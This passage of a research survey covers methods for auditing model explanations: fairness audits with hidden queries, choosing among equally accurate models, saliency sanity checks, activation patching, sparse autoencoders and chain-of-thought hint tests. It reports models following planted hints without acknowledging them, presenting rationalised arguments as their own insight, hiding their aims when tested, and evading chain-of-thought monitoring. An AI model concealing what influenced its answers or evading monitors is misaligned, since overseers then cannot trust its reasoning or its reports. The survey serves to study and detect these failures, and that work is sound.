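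*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an auditor can catch such behaviour by knowing roughly what honest answers look like. In its set-up, the auditor sends the model a batch of cases and compares the rates at which it accepts two groups of people. An unfair operator changes as few answers as it can to make the rates equal. The auditor then checks whether the answers are fair and whether they could plausibly have come from an honest operator.

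The second check fails if the operator knows what the auditor considers plausible, because the operator can then pick answers that are both fair and plausible. The theory assumes that such answers exist. The auditor therefore can't use a public dataset as a benchmark. It needs private data with known correct answers, and it treats the operator as dishonest if the operator's answers on these data contain too many errors.

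How well this works depends on the ratio δ/τ, where δ is the distance between the auditor's own labels and the nearest set of answers that would pass the fairness test, and τ is the largest error the auditor tolerates. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive a detection rate by assuming that every model within the tolerance is equally likely. Their printed formula can give probabilities above 1, so one sign needs reversing. Once corrected, it implies that an auditor with 100 labelled cases catches the manipulation about a fifth of the time when the ratio is 0.1 and about three-quarters of the time when it is 0.2. If the auditor's own labels would already pass the fairness test, the ratio is zero and the auditor never catches the manipulation.

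A smaller tolerance τ makes detection more likely but also increases the risk of accusing an honest bank whose model is merely unusual. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that an honest operator always falls within the tolerance.

### Audits in which the operator cannot see the queries

Godinot and colleagues hide the queries instead. Their protocol uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets someone look up a database entry without revealing which one.

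1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The operator runs its model on all of them and stores the decisions in a table. It sends the auditor a commitment, a short string that binds it to the table without revealing the contents.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of the cases and sends an encrypted request for each one. The operator computes on the encrypted request and the whole table, and returns an encrypted answer that only the auditor can read. The auditor can verify that the answers came from the committed table.
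4. The auditor calculates the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates and passes the operator if it is small enough.

The sample also contains a few canaries, cases where the auditor already knows the model's real answer, for instance from using the public service as an ordinary customer. If the table has a different answer for a canary, the auditor knows the operator misreported it.

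In an ordinary audit, a small lie can be enough. With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, an operator can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. When the queries are hidden, it has to falsify answers throughout the table. Godinot and colleagues prove that an operator can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by changing

m = (d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) · N_min

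answers, rounded up. Here d is the true difference in acceptance rates, ε is the permitted difference, and n_min and N_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the sample and in the candidate set. In this formula, δ is the operator's accepted risk of failing. The square root is a safety margin, because the operator does not know which sample the auditor will draw.

Godinot and colleagues describe m as a lower bound on the operator's effort, but the theorem proves only that m changes are enough, and fewer might do. This affects their results because the chance that a canary exposes the operator depends on the share of answers the operator changes. With k canaries, the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − q·m/N)^k, where N is the number of candidates and q is the probability that the operator fails to recognise a canary. Without the safety margin, the operator would change the same share of answers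 as in an ordinary audit, provided the groups have the same proportions, so the canaries would work no better than before.

The experiments covered seven combinations of dataset and protected group, and in each the operator tried to hide half of its unfairness. On COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, with race as the protected attribute and 50 canaries, an ordinary audit caught the operator 68 per cent of the time and an audit with hidden queries 90 per cent. On a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8 per cent of the candidates, the rates were 1.5 and 2.8 per cent.

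The improvement is probably overstated. By the paper's formula, the safety margin exceeded the permitted difference in all seven cases, so the operator could not reach its target. Godinot and colleagues then assumed that the operator removed all of its unfairness instead of half, which roughly doubled the share of changed answers. An operator on COMPAS that accepted about a 50 per cent chance of failing could change 78 of the 2,778 answers, and the canaries would detect it 68 per cent of the time, as before.

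The cryptography adds little overhead. Looking up an entry in a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of traffic, not counting the initial set-up. A lookup in an 8-gibibyte table took 3.6 seconds. The operator also has to run its model on every candidate. In the experiments, that meant running it on twice as many cases as the auditor sampled.

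Both kinds of audit compare only acceptance rates, so a bank could pass even if every reason in its refusal letters were false. Godinot and colleagues say that their protocol can handle other measures if the auditor can calculate how far one changed entry could shift the result. The share of false counterfactuals meets this condition. For the auditor to measure it, the table would have to hold an explanation for each case, and the candidates would have to include the altered applications that the counterfactuals describe. Letters from real customers could serve as canaries, provided the bank's method always gives the same explanation for the same application.

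Private knowledge is harder to extend to explanations. An auditor may know that an applicant deserved a loan without knowing why the model refused her. If Bordt and colleagues are right that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, the auditor has no benchmark for the explanation.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

All these audits start from a fixed model, but the operator also chooses the model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies operators who exploit the fact that equally accurate models often disagree about individuals. An operator can edit a trained model directly to change one person's result, but an auditor with the training data and code would discover the edit. The operator can instead train many reasonable models and keep the one it likes best.

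To test the second approach, Chou and colleagues trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models on each of four datasets, varying the model type, settings and data handling. One of the datasets, HELOC, covers applicants for home-equity credit. They started from a reference model that a well-meaning analyst might have chosen. They then counted the people who would get the opposite decision from at least one other model that performed almost as well, meaning that the average squared error of its predicted probabilities was within 1 or 5 per cent of the reference model's.

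| Dataset | People tested | Reversible within 1% | Within 1%, with extra checks | Reversible within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| COMPAS | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Census income | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German Credit | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

The extra checks covered other measures of accuracy and the difference in favourable decisions between groups. They reduced the problem but did not remove it.

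The percentages cover people whose decisions could be reversed one at a time, often with a different model for each, so a bank that uses one model for everyone could not reverse them all at once. The danger is greater in a dispute about one person, where the operator might defend its decision with a newly trained model. The highest figures also come from the smallest datasets, where a small difference in score is weak evidence that one model is better.

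An auditor who reruns the bank's code on the bank's data will get exactly the model the bank disclosed, because the bank did train it that way. But the auditor will learn nothing from the rerun about the models the bank discarded.

Chou and colleagues measured changes in decisions and in a climate estimate, not in explanations. But explanations may change too. In the diabetes experiment by Bordt and colleagues, two models that nearly always agreed could still have different explanations. A bank could choose, from models that refuse the same applicants, the one with the most harmless explanations. Sharma and colleagues call a similar practice X-hacking.

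Chou and colleagues propose pre-registration as a remedy. The operator commits to a plan for training and selecting models before it starts, and the auditor later checks that the disclosed model is the one the plan leads to. This suits one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. They consider it less practical for a model that a company constantly updates, and recommend that the company keep dated versions so that a refused applicant can contest the decision of the version that scored her. They found no setting that requires pre-registration among the 54 laws, guidelines and standards they reviewed.

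Pre-registration also has to come before the search for a model. A bank could train hundreds of models in private, pick its favourite and then register a plan that leads to it. A regulator could make this harder by drawing the random seeds after the bank registers its plan, but the bank could still have used its private runs to choose the features and model type.

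## Faithfulness tests with full access to the model

Suppose the bank is honest, uses a single model, and gives an auditor the weights, code and settings. The auditor can confirm that the weights reproduce the recorded scores and can rerun the explanation method. But the auditor can't check directly whether the explanation is faithful, because they have no correct explanation to compare it with. Instead, they have to change the model or its input and check whether the results are what they would expect if the explanation were faithful.

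Researchers developed many of these tests on image classifiers. A feature-attribution method gives each pixel a score for how much it affected the model's output, and the scores form a map that people can lay over the picture. LIME and SHAP score the facts in a loan application in a similar way.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a saliency map describes what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. They computed maps for trained networks, then replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output. After each step, they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. They also compared maps from normal networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise the training images.

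Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. The maps from both failed methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the model. These methods would outline a bird in a photograph even for an untrained network, so a map can look convincing without depending on what the model learned.

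Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its result depended on the measure of similarity. The bird stayed visible, and the maps remained similar to the originals when compared without their plus and minus signs. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

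Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the test is a poor way to rank methods. Pure noise does extremely well on it, because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. A faithful map should not change completely, because randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map would give the grass a score near zero both before and after randomisation.

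Binder and colleagues also covered the parts of each image that each method marked as important and measured how far the model's output fell. On this test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods that had done better under randomisation.

They did not dispute that a good map should depend on the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise describes the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one as a complementary check. That check randomised the last three layers of an image network. One method's maps were almost identical to the originals on two similarity measures (about 0.99 and 1.00) but scored only 0.45 to 0.56 on a third.

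An auditor can safely reject an explanation method whose maps stay the same after every weight in the model is randomized. But a method that passes this test may still give a wrong explanation for a particular applicant.

### Deleting features

Deletion tests examine individual explanations. The tester removes pixels from the image, starting with those the explanation scored highest, and records how quickly the model loses confidence in its answer. Insertion tests start with a blank or blurred image and add the highest-scoring pixels first. Both remain common, according to *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), although their results can be sensitive to the settings.

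The main objection is that the tester has to replace a removed pixel with something, such as a flat grey, and the model was not trained on pictures with grey patches. Its confidence may fall because the altered picture is unlike its training data, even if the missing pixels did not matter.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.7 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the images, but the original network could not use it because it had not been trained on images like these.

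A test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) deletes the pixels that an explanation method scores highest from all the training and test images, then trains new networks on what remains. If the method is good, the new networks should be much less accurate. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy maps did far better.

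Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. It may learn to use pixels the original ignored. An auditor who applied ROAR to the bank's model would be testing an explanation of one model on another.

A map's shape can also improve its ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, point out that blurring a map cannot add information about the model, since the blur uses only the map. Yet in the 2026 version of their paper, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a different smoothing filter improved it in 74. Smoothing makes the test delete solid patches, which destroys more information than deleting scattered pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Networks retrained on bird photographs reached 71 per cent accuracy when half the pixels were deleted at random, but 28 per cent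 when the deleted half was one random rectangle.

If the model isn't retrained, the result depends heavily on what replaces the deleted features. Suppose a loan model adds 2 points for each $5,000 of income and 5 points for each year in the applicant's current job. The applicant earns $40,000 and has been in her job for one year. Setting her income to zero lowers her score by 16 points, and setting her years in the job to zero lowers it by 5, so income looks more important. But if a test added equal amounts of noise to both features, counting income in steps of $5,000 and time in the job in years, it would rank time in the job first, because each year changes the score by 5 points and each $5,000 changes it by only 2.

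In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that the choice of replacement can change which explanation method scores highest, even for a linear model. They also tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images, and the ranking by deletion varied widely with the replacement. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the images close to the training data. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80 per cent of its score came from images far outside the training data. They designed a replacement tailored to each model, which reduced the problem. An operator that reports a deletion score therefore needs to declare the replacement, just as it needs to declare LIME's kernel width.

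Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, found another way for a misleading map to score well. They optimised maps directly for the insertion score, and these beat all the established methods they tested. They then looked inside the convolutional networks to see how the partial images produced the right answer.

For each complete image, the researchers switched off internal channels one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the model's confidence, until confidence fell below half its original level. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off. The optimised maps kept about 79 to 82 per cent of their score, so the model was mostly reaching the same answer from the partial images through different channels from those it used for the complete image. An auditor who saw only the outputs could not have discovered this.

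In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that for many kinds of model, including neural networks, methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at answering some questions about the model's behaviour. They recommend defining the question exactly, then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

### Activation patching

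Mechanistic interpretability researchers make more detailed claims. They try to identify a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a task inside a model. Activation patching is one of their main tools.

Suppose a language model has to close a quotation with either a double or a single quotation mark. A researcher wants to know whether one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, affects the choice.

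1. The researcher runs the model on a text that opens with a double quotation mark. The score for a double closing mark is 4 points higher than the score for a single one.
2. The researcher changes the opening mark to a single one, runs the model again and saves its activations. Now the double mark scores 4 points lower.
3. The researcher returns to the first text but replaces the head's output with the one saved from the second run. The double mark now scores 2 points lower than the single mark.
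4. The researcher restores the head and repeats the test on the others.

Patching this one head moved the difference by 6 of the 8 points that separate the two runs. The researcher can conclude that, for this text, the head's output differs with the opening mark and the model's choice depends on that output, which is more than a probe can establish.

The result does not show that the head itself detects quotation marks, because the head may pass on information that an earlier layer computed. It also does not show that only this head could do the job, or that the head matters in other texts.

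### Why different circuits can pass the same test

Suppose the model has two such heads. Each outputs 1 if the quotation opened with a double mark and 0 if it opened with a single one, and the model produces a double mark if either output is 1.

Patching one head from the single-mark run into the double-mark run has no effect, because the other head still outputs 1. A researcher who tests the heads one at a time in this direction will conclude that neither matters. Patching either head in the opposite direction changes the answer, so each head looks sufficient. A circuit that contains only one of the heads reproduces all the model's choices, whichever head it is. Comparing choices therefore cannot distinguish these two circuits, and neither describes the whole mechanism.

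Real models have backups like this. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) selected two heads that appeared to handle quotation marks in a model about the size of GPT-2 small (roughly 124 million parameters). With both heads removed, the model still got 1,256 of 1,280 choices right.

Patching can also change a model's output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose one activation is 1 after a double quotation mark and −1 after a single one, but later layers ignore it. A second activation would affect the model's choice, but it is always 0 in ordinary text. If a researcher patches from a single-mark text into a double-mark text along the diagonal, the direction that mixes the two activations equally, (1, 0) becomes (0, −1). The second activation is no longer 0, so the model's choice may change. The researcher may then conclude that the diagonal carries the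 information about quotation marks, although the model never used it that way.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a case that Makelov and colleagues reported in 2024. Patching what seemed to be the right direction changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction perpendicular to it.

Lin and Liu argue that researchers should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a test result would single out the claimed mechanism. For activation patching, they list three: the circuit includes every route that matters, patching does not switch on a dormant route, and the measured output captures the behaviour in question. They checked for such statements in ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods.

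| What Lin and Liu looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of identification assumptions (yes = a dedicated section) | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could prove the claim wrong | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A good test score offered as causal evidence without separate assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the counts do not show how common the problem is across the field. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers and judged that between 19 and 26 of them used test scores in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu also stress that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders could not have known this because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

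A paper that doesn't state its assumptions may still describe the right circuit, but an auditor who wants to rely on it has to work out those assumptions and test them separately.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to split them into simpler parts. It rewrites a list of activations x as

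x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately while keeping most of the f values at zero. Researchers call the directions features, and they label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model in 2024.

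This training does not test whether the model uses the features. The best evidence that it does comes from steering, in which researchers turn a feature up and watch the model's behaviour change. Lin and Liu accept that steering can show that a feature affects behaviour, but not that it can show that the model computes in those units.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan files, in which low income and a recent job change often appear together. One dictionary might have a separate feature for each fact, while another has a single feature for the combination. The two could reproduce the activations equally well, but for a file with both facts, the first needs two active features and the second needs only one. The bank could therefore report "low income" or "low income after a job change" as the model's concept, depending on which dictionary it had trained.

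Leask and colleagues found a similar dependence in 2025, as Lin and Liu recount. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model, and about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one. The smaller one may have lacked room for them, so their absence alone is weak evidence against them. But Leask and colleagues also found that features from a larger autoencoder could be broken down into combinations of features from a smaller one, which makes it hard to regard either set as the model's basic units.

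In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of methods for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning both worked better than sparse autoencoders. This result is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a feature can accurately describe what a model is doing without giving researchers a good way to control it.

An operator who explains a decision with these features should therefore declare which dictionary it used and how large that dictionary is. An auditor with the weights can then remove the reported feature and see whether the decision changes.

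### Circuits that a solver can check

Somani wants explanations that a computer can prove or refute. A solver is a program that takes a precise claim about a declared set of inputs (the domain) and tries either to prove it or to find a counterexample. Somani uses one to check four claims about a circuit:

- Equivalence: for every input in the domain, the circuit makes the same choice as a short program that serves as the explanation.
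- Invariance: changes to the input that are irrelevant to the task do not affect the choice.
- Edge necessity: cutting any one of the circuit's connections changes the choice for at least one input.
- Robustness: no change of up to ε in each of the circuit's final activations can alter the choice.

The claims concern only a choice between set candidates, such as a double or a single quotation mark, not everything the model might write.

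Somani first proved all four for circuits in a model with about 8,000 parameters. It had two tasks, choosing a closing quotation mark and choosing a closing bracket, each with 128 possible inputs. Running the model on every input would be enough to check equivalence. Robustness needs a proof, because there are infinitely many small changes to consider. If the last step of the model is linear and the winning candidate leads another by m points, the lead is safe when

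m > ε · Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights that the two candidates give to activation i. The right-hand side is the most that the changes could take off the lead.

In the model the size of GPT-2, Somani first looked for existing circuits and kept finding ones that were almost right. Two successive circuits for brackets chose correctly on 247 and 255 of 256 new prompts. A later one chose correctly on all 512, but it included all 144 attention heads and so explained very little. A circuit for quotation marks, with 17 connections, failed on one of 512 prompts.

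Somani then rebuilt the model to make it easier to verify, removing its normalisation layers, replacing selected attention heads with short symbolic programs, and adjusting only the parts that read out those programs' results. In the rebuilt model, a quotation-mark circuit with three connections satisfied all four claims on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, with ε = 0.01. The checks took about 67 seconds.

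These proofs apply to the rebuilt model and that list of prompts. Somani does not claim that the original model works the same way, and reports a counterexample from outside the list. If a bank deployed a rebuilt model, the proofs would at least be about the model in use. But the backup route that handled 1,256 prompts without the two heads would still be there, so the proofs show what the circuit computes without showing that the complete model's answers depend on it.

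In a separate experiment, Somani used a solver to test explanations of circuits derived from earlier work by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. A proposed program for tracking quotation marks had matched every example in the dataset. But the solver found a three-symbol sequence (an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark) on which the program chose a double quotation mark and the circuit chose a single one. A program for counting brackets passed the solver's check. Both checks used a small network that imitated the circuit, so they are less direct than a proof about the circuit itself.

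### Replication on open weights

Somani could run that last experiment because Gao and colleagues had released their circuits. The program that failed was Somani's own proposal, so the experiment was not a replication of Gao and colleagues' findings. The rebuilt quotation-mark circuit comes closer to a replication, because in both circuits an early layer detects the mark and a later head copies its type. But Somani compares only the broad structure and does not claim that the circuits are the same.

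The weight-randomisation test has been replicated more clearly. Adebayo and colleagues developed it at Google Brain, and a different group, Binder and colleagues, later confirmed that Guided Backpropagation does badly on it. Binder's group used public image networks such as VGG-16, so they could randomise chosen layers themselves and see how much of the original signal survived. This let them reproduce the result and show why it did not justify dismissing Guided Backpropagation.

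Outsiders cannot do the same for Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet, because the company has not released the weights. They cannot train a dictionary of a different size on the model's activations, remove a feature to see whether the behaviour disappears, or patch the components that supposedly produce it. They can apply Anthropic's method to an open model to test whether it works there, but this does not show whether Anthropic described its own model correctly. They can also query Claude 3 Sonnet to test predictions based on an explanation, although a different mechanism might produce the same behaviour.

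Publishing saved activations would help only in part. Other researchers could use them to train a new dictionary and compare the features, but to change an activation and run the rest of the model, they would need the weights or an interface that let them run their own experiments.

### The open-box fallacy

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that understanding a model's internals provides useful evidence. However, they consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the deciding condition for deploying the model.

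Konrad and colleagues argue that understanding a system's mechanism is unnecessary where people can check its outputs independently. They also consider it insufficient, because a well-understood system may still have nobody to monitor it, hear appeals or withdraw it when it fails. Societies allow surgeons to practise on the basis of training, examinations, supervised practice and monitoring, without a theory of how each surgeon thinks. Konrad and colleagues want regulators to approve AI systems for specific uses in a similar way, and to withhold approval if any of six safeguards is missing: a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible party, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawal.

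A clinical study found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's activations and how well the model's outputs reflected them. A probe might therefore detect a hazard in the activations even when the model's answer doesn't reflect it.

One objection is that a model with hidden aims might behave well whenever anyone tests it, so only inspecting its internals would reveal the problem. Konrad and colleagues concede that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect such aims, but reply that finding a problem does not mean anyone can correct it, and that inspection should remain one kind of evidence among several.

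Their argument is about whether to allow a system to be used, not whether its explanations are true. A surgeon's permission to practise does not prove that she gave the real reason for an operation, and permission to use a model does not prove that the bank's letter gives the real reason for a refusal. Konrad and colleagues rate US credit rules highly for contestability, partly because lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal. An applicant who cannot check whether the model relied on her income can correct a wrong income figure, but she has little basis for disputing that income was the reason.

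## Tests of explanations written in words

A language model can produce an explanation that a loan applicant could read without technical training. The explanation may be the model's own chain of thought or an activation verbaliser's description of the model's activations. Either can be fluent but false, so researchers test them in cases where they already know part of the right explanation.

### Chain of thought

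Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a chain of thought comes from the model itself, and it can help produce the answer because the model takes the text written so far as input for each further word. A language model does a limited amount of calculation in one forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces each word. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them, much as a person does long multiplication on paper.

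Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguished "CoT-as-computation", where the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer, from rationalisation, where the model could have reached its answer in one pass and the text only justifies it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, point out that nothing forces the real reason to appear in a rationalisation. A model may need little calculation to refuse a loan, so the reasoning printed above the refusal could be of either kind.

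People use the chain of thought as an explanation because they can read it without access to the model's weights. Developers also run monitors over it, hoping to catch harmful plans before a model acts on them. Both uses depend on the text including whatever influenced the answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can check this by adding an influence of their own.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
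2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge that the hint mattered.

The acknowledgement rate is the count from step 4 divided by the number of cases kept in step 3. *CRoS* (2026) uses this definition and includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so that the model's own mistakes don't count. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model can easily pick the hinted option by chance in a multiple-choice test. If a model chooses option B 5 per cent of the time without a hint and 45 per cent of the time with one, about one in nine of the answers that seem to follow the hint would probably have been B anyway.

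The method dates to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that planted cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Dhoot and colleagues recount that these chains of thought also frequently omitted cues the models had used.

Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 60 difficult science questions that it had got right in at least two of four earlier attempts. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a tag near the question. The researchers measured hidden influence as the share of questions on which the model followed the hint without acknowledging it, minus the share on which it chose the same option with no hint. The result ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b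 to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. A score of 0.03 is about two of the 60 questions, which is hard to tell from chance.

A follow-up experiment used hints that revealed the wrong answer only after a calculation. Hidden influence fell close to zero for most models, and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always acknowledged them. This fits the argument that a model must write down calculations it cannot do in one pass. But the models may have been less likely to use a hint once they had to reason about it openly, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

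Models also differ in when they have to write things down. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much more accurately each model decoded a hint when it could reason in writing. For hints that required multiplying long numbers, GPT-5.5 gained 44 to 56 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.8 at most 12, so an auditor can't assume that a result for one model holds for another. Even where models could decode a hint without writing anything, the rate at which they followed it without acknowledging it never exceeded 30 per cent. But none of the prompts asked the models to hide the hint, and training a model against a monitor might stop it from acknowledging hints.

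Ordinary training can also change how openly a model acknowledges hints. Using public checkpoints of OLMo 3, Dhoot and colleagues found that the model followed simple hints most often after supervised fine-tuning, but also acknowledged them most openly at that stage. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint conflicted with it, and wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers, it followed fewer hints and acknowledged a smaller share of those it followed. It tended to construct an argument that ended at the hinted answer and present it as its own insight, so a reader who saw only the argument would have no reason to suspect a hint.

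The hint test can prove that a model's reasoning leaves out something important, but not that the reasoning is complete, because the tester knows only about the influence they planted. The reasoning from a bank's model might mention every planted hint and still omit an applicant's postcode, even if the postcode affected the decision.

### Where the hint comes from and who judges the answer

The tester has to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, point out that a model can mention a user's politics once and then argue for the user's side throughout without stating a decision to do so. They count a text as an acknowledgement only if it states the decision to tailor the answer.

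Gema and colleagues' 5,000 test cases contain clues about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative views. A clue either states the preference or leaves the model to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. It appears in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's files. Some answers would match the preference even without the clue, so they include only cases in which the same model took no firm position when the clue was absent. This reduces chance matches but may not remove them all.

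All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the clue came through a tool than when the same words were typed into the question. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the two channels. A bank's model would probably receive an applicant's records through tools, so a test with hints typed into the question could make its reasoning look more open than it is.

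The rates also depend on the judge, which in these experiments is another language model. GPT-5.6-Luna found more stated decisions than Claude Haiku 4.5 for every model, and the choice of judge changed how some models ranked. The effects of the channel and of directness remained under both judges. An operator that publishes an acknowledgement rate therefore needs to state which hint, channel, definition and judge it used.

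### Hidden and summarised reasoning

An operator can also withhold the chain of thought or show only a summary. The summary is a post-hoc explanation of the chain of thought, which may itself be unfaithful. Suppose the raw reasoning acknowledges a hint in 60 per cent of relevant cases, and the summariser keeps half of those acknowledgements. A tester who sees only summaries will measure 30 per cent, the same result as if the model had acknowledged 30 per cent of hints and the summariser had kept every acknowledgement.

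A user who sees only a summary also loses the wrong turns, changes of mind and intermediate calculations that a complex hint forces a model to write down. The summary can therefore remove the evidence that makes reasoning worth monitoring. The user cannot check correct execution either, because nothing links the summary to the text that preceded the answer. Only an evaluator who gets the raw reasoning from the operator can compare the two.

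This uncertainty affects research on closed models. Dhoot and colleagues do not specify in their main text whether they scored raw or summarised reasoning for models such as GPT-5.5. If they scored summaries, the summariser's omissions could explain part of GPT-5.5's high figure.

Raw reasoning can also become less informative. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. This finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. It concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

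Astra uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), some outside experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies eventually extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. If a model can do more calculation before each word, fewer tasks will force it to write its steps down.

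### What a verbaliser may already know

Activation verbalisers are meant to reveal what a model does not write. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, sort them by how they are trained, if at all. Some need no training: a researcher inserts an activation into another language model and asks what the activation represents. Others are trained on questions about a text, with answers the researcher already knows. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are trained by turning activations into text and back into activations.

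A verbaliser is a language model with knowledge of its own. If an activation comes from a sentence about the United States and the verbaliser outputs "dollar", the activation may have encoded the currency, or it may have encoded only the country and the verbaliser supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined whether a verbaliser's descriptions contain information from the target model, whose activations the verbaliser describes. They tested Patchscopes, which needs no training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the verbaliser to answer questions.

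They first gave a model the input text and the question but no activations. Llama 3 averaged 64 per cent on six sets of factual questions, the same as LIT and far above Patchscopes, at 38 per cent. With a Ministral model, the text alone gave 68 per cent, LIT 61 and Patchscopes 27. They then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama 3 answer the questions from the reconstruction. Its score was never more than 8 percentage points below LIT's on any set. A verbaliser can therefore do well on these questions by recovering the input, without reporting anything that the target model added to it.

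To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people. They then asked verbalisers that had not seen the biographies about six attributes, such as each person's country and favourite food. In one version, the attributes fitted what each person's name suggested. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in a third they made up both the people and the attributes. The table shows how often each method named the right country.

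| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| People and attributes made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT did well only when a name revealed the answer. With the shuffled biographies, the verbalisers' answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. The researchers had confirmed that the target learned the made-up attributes, so the zeros in the last row did not result from the target lacking that knowledge.

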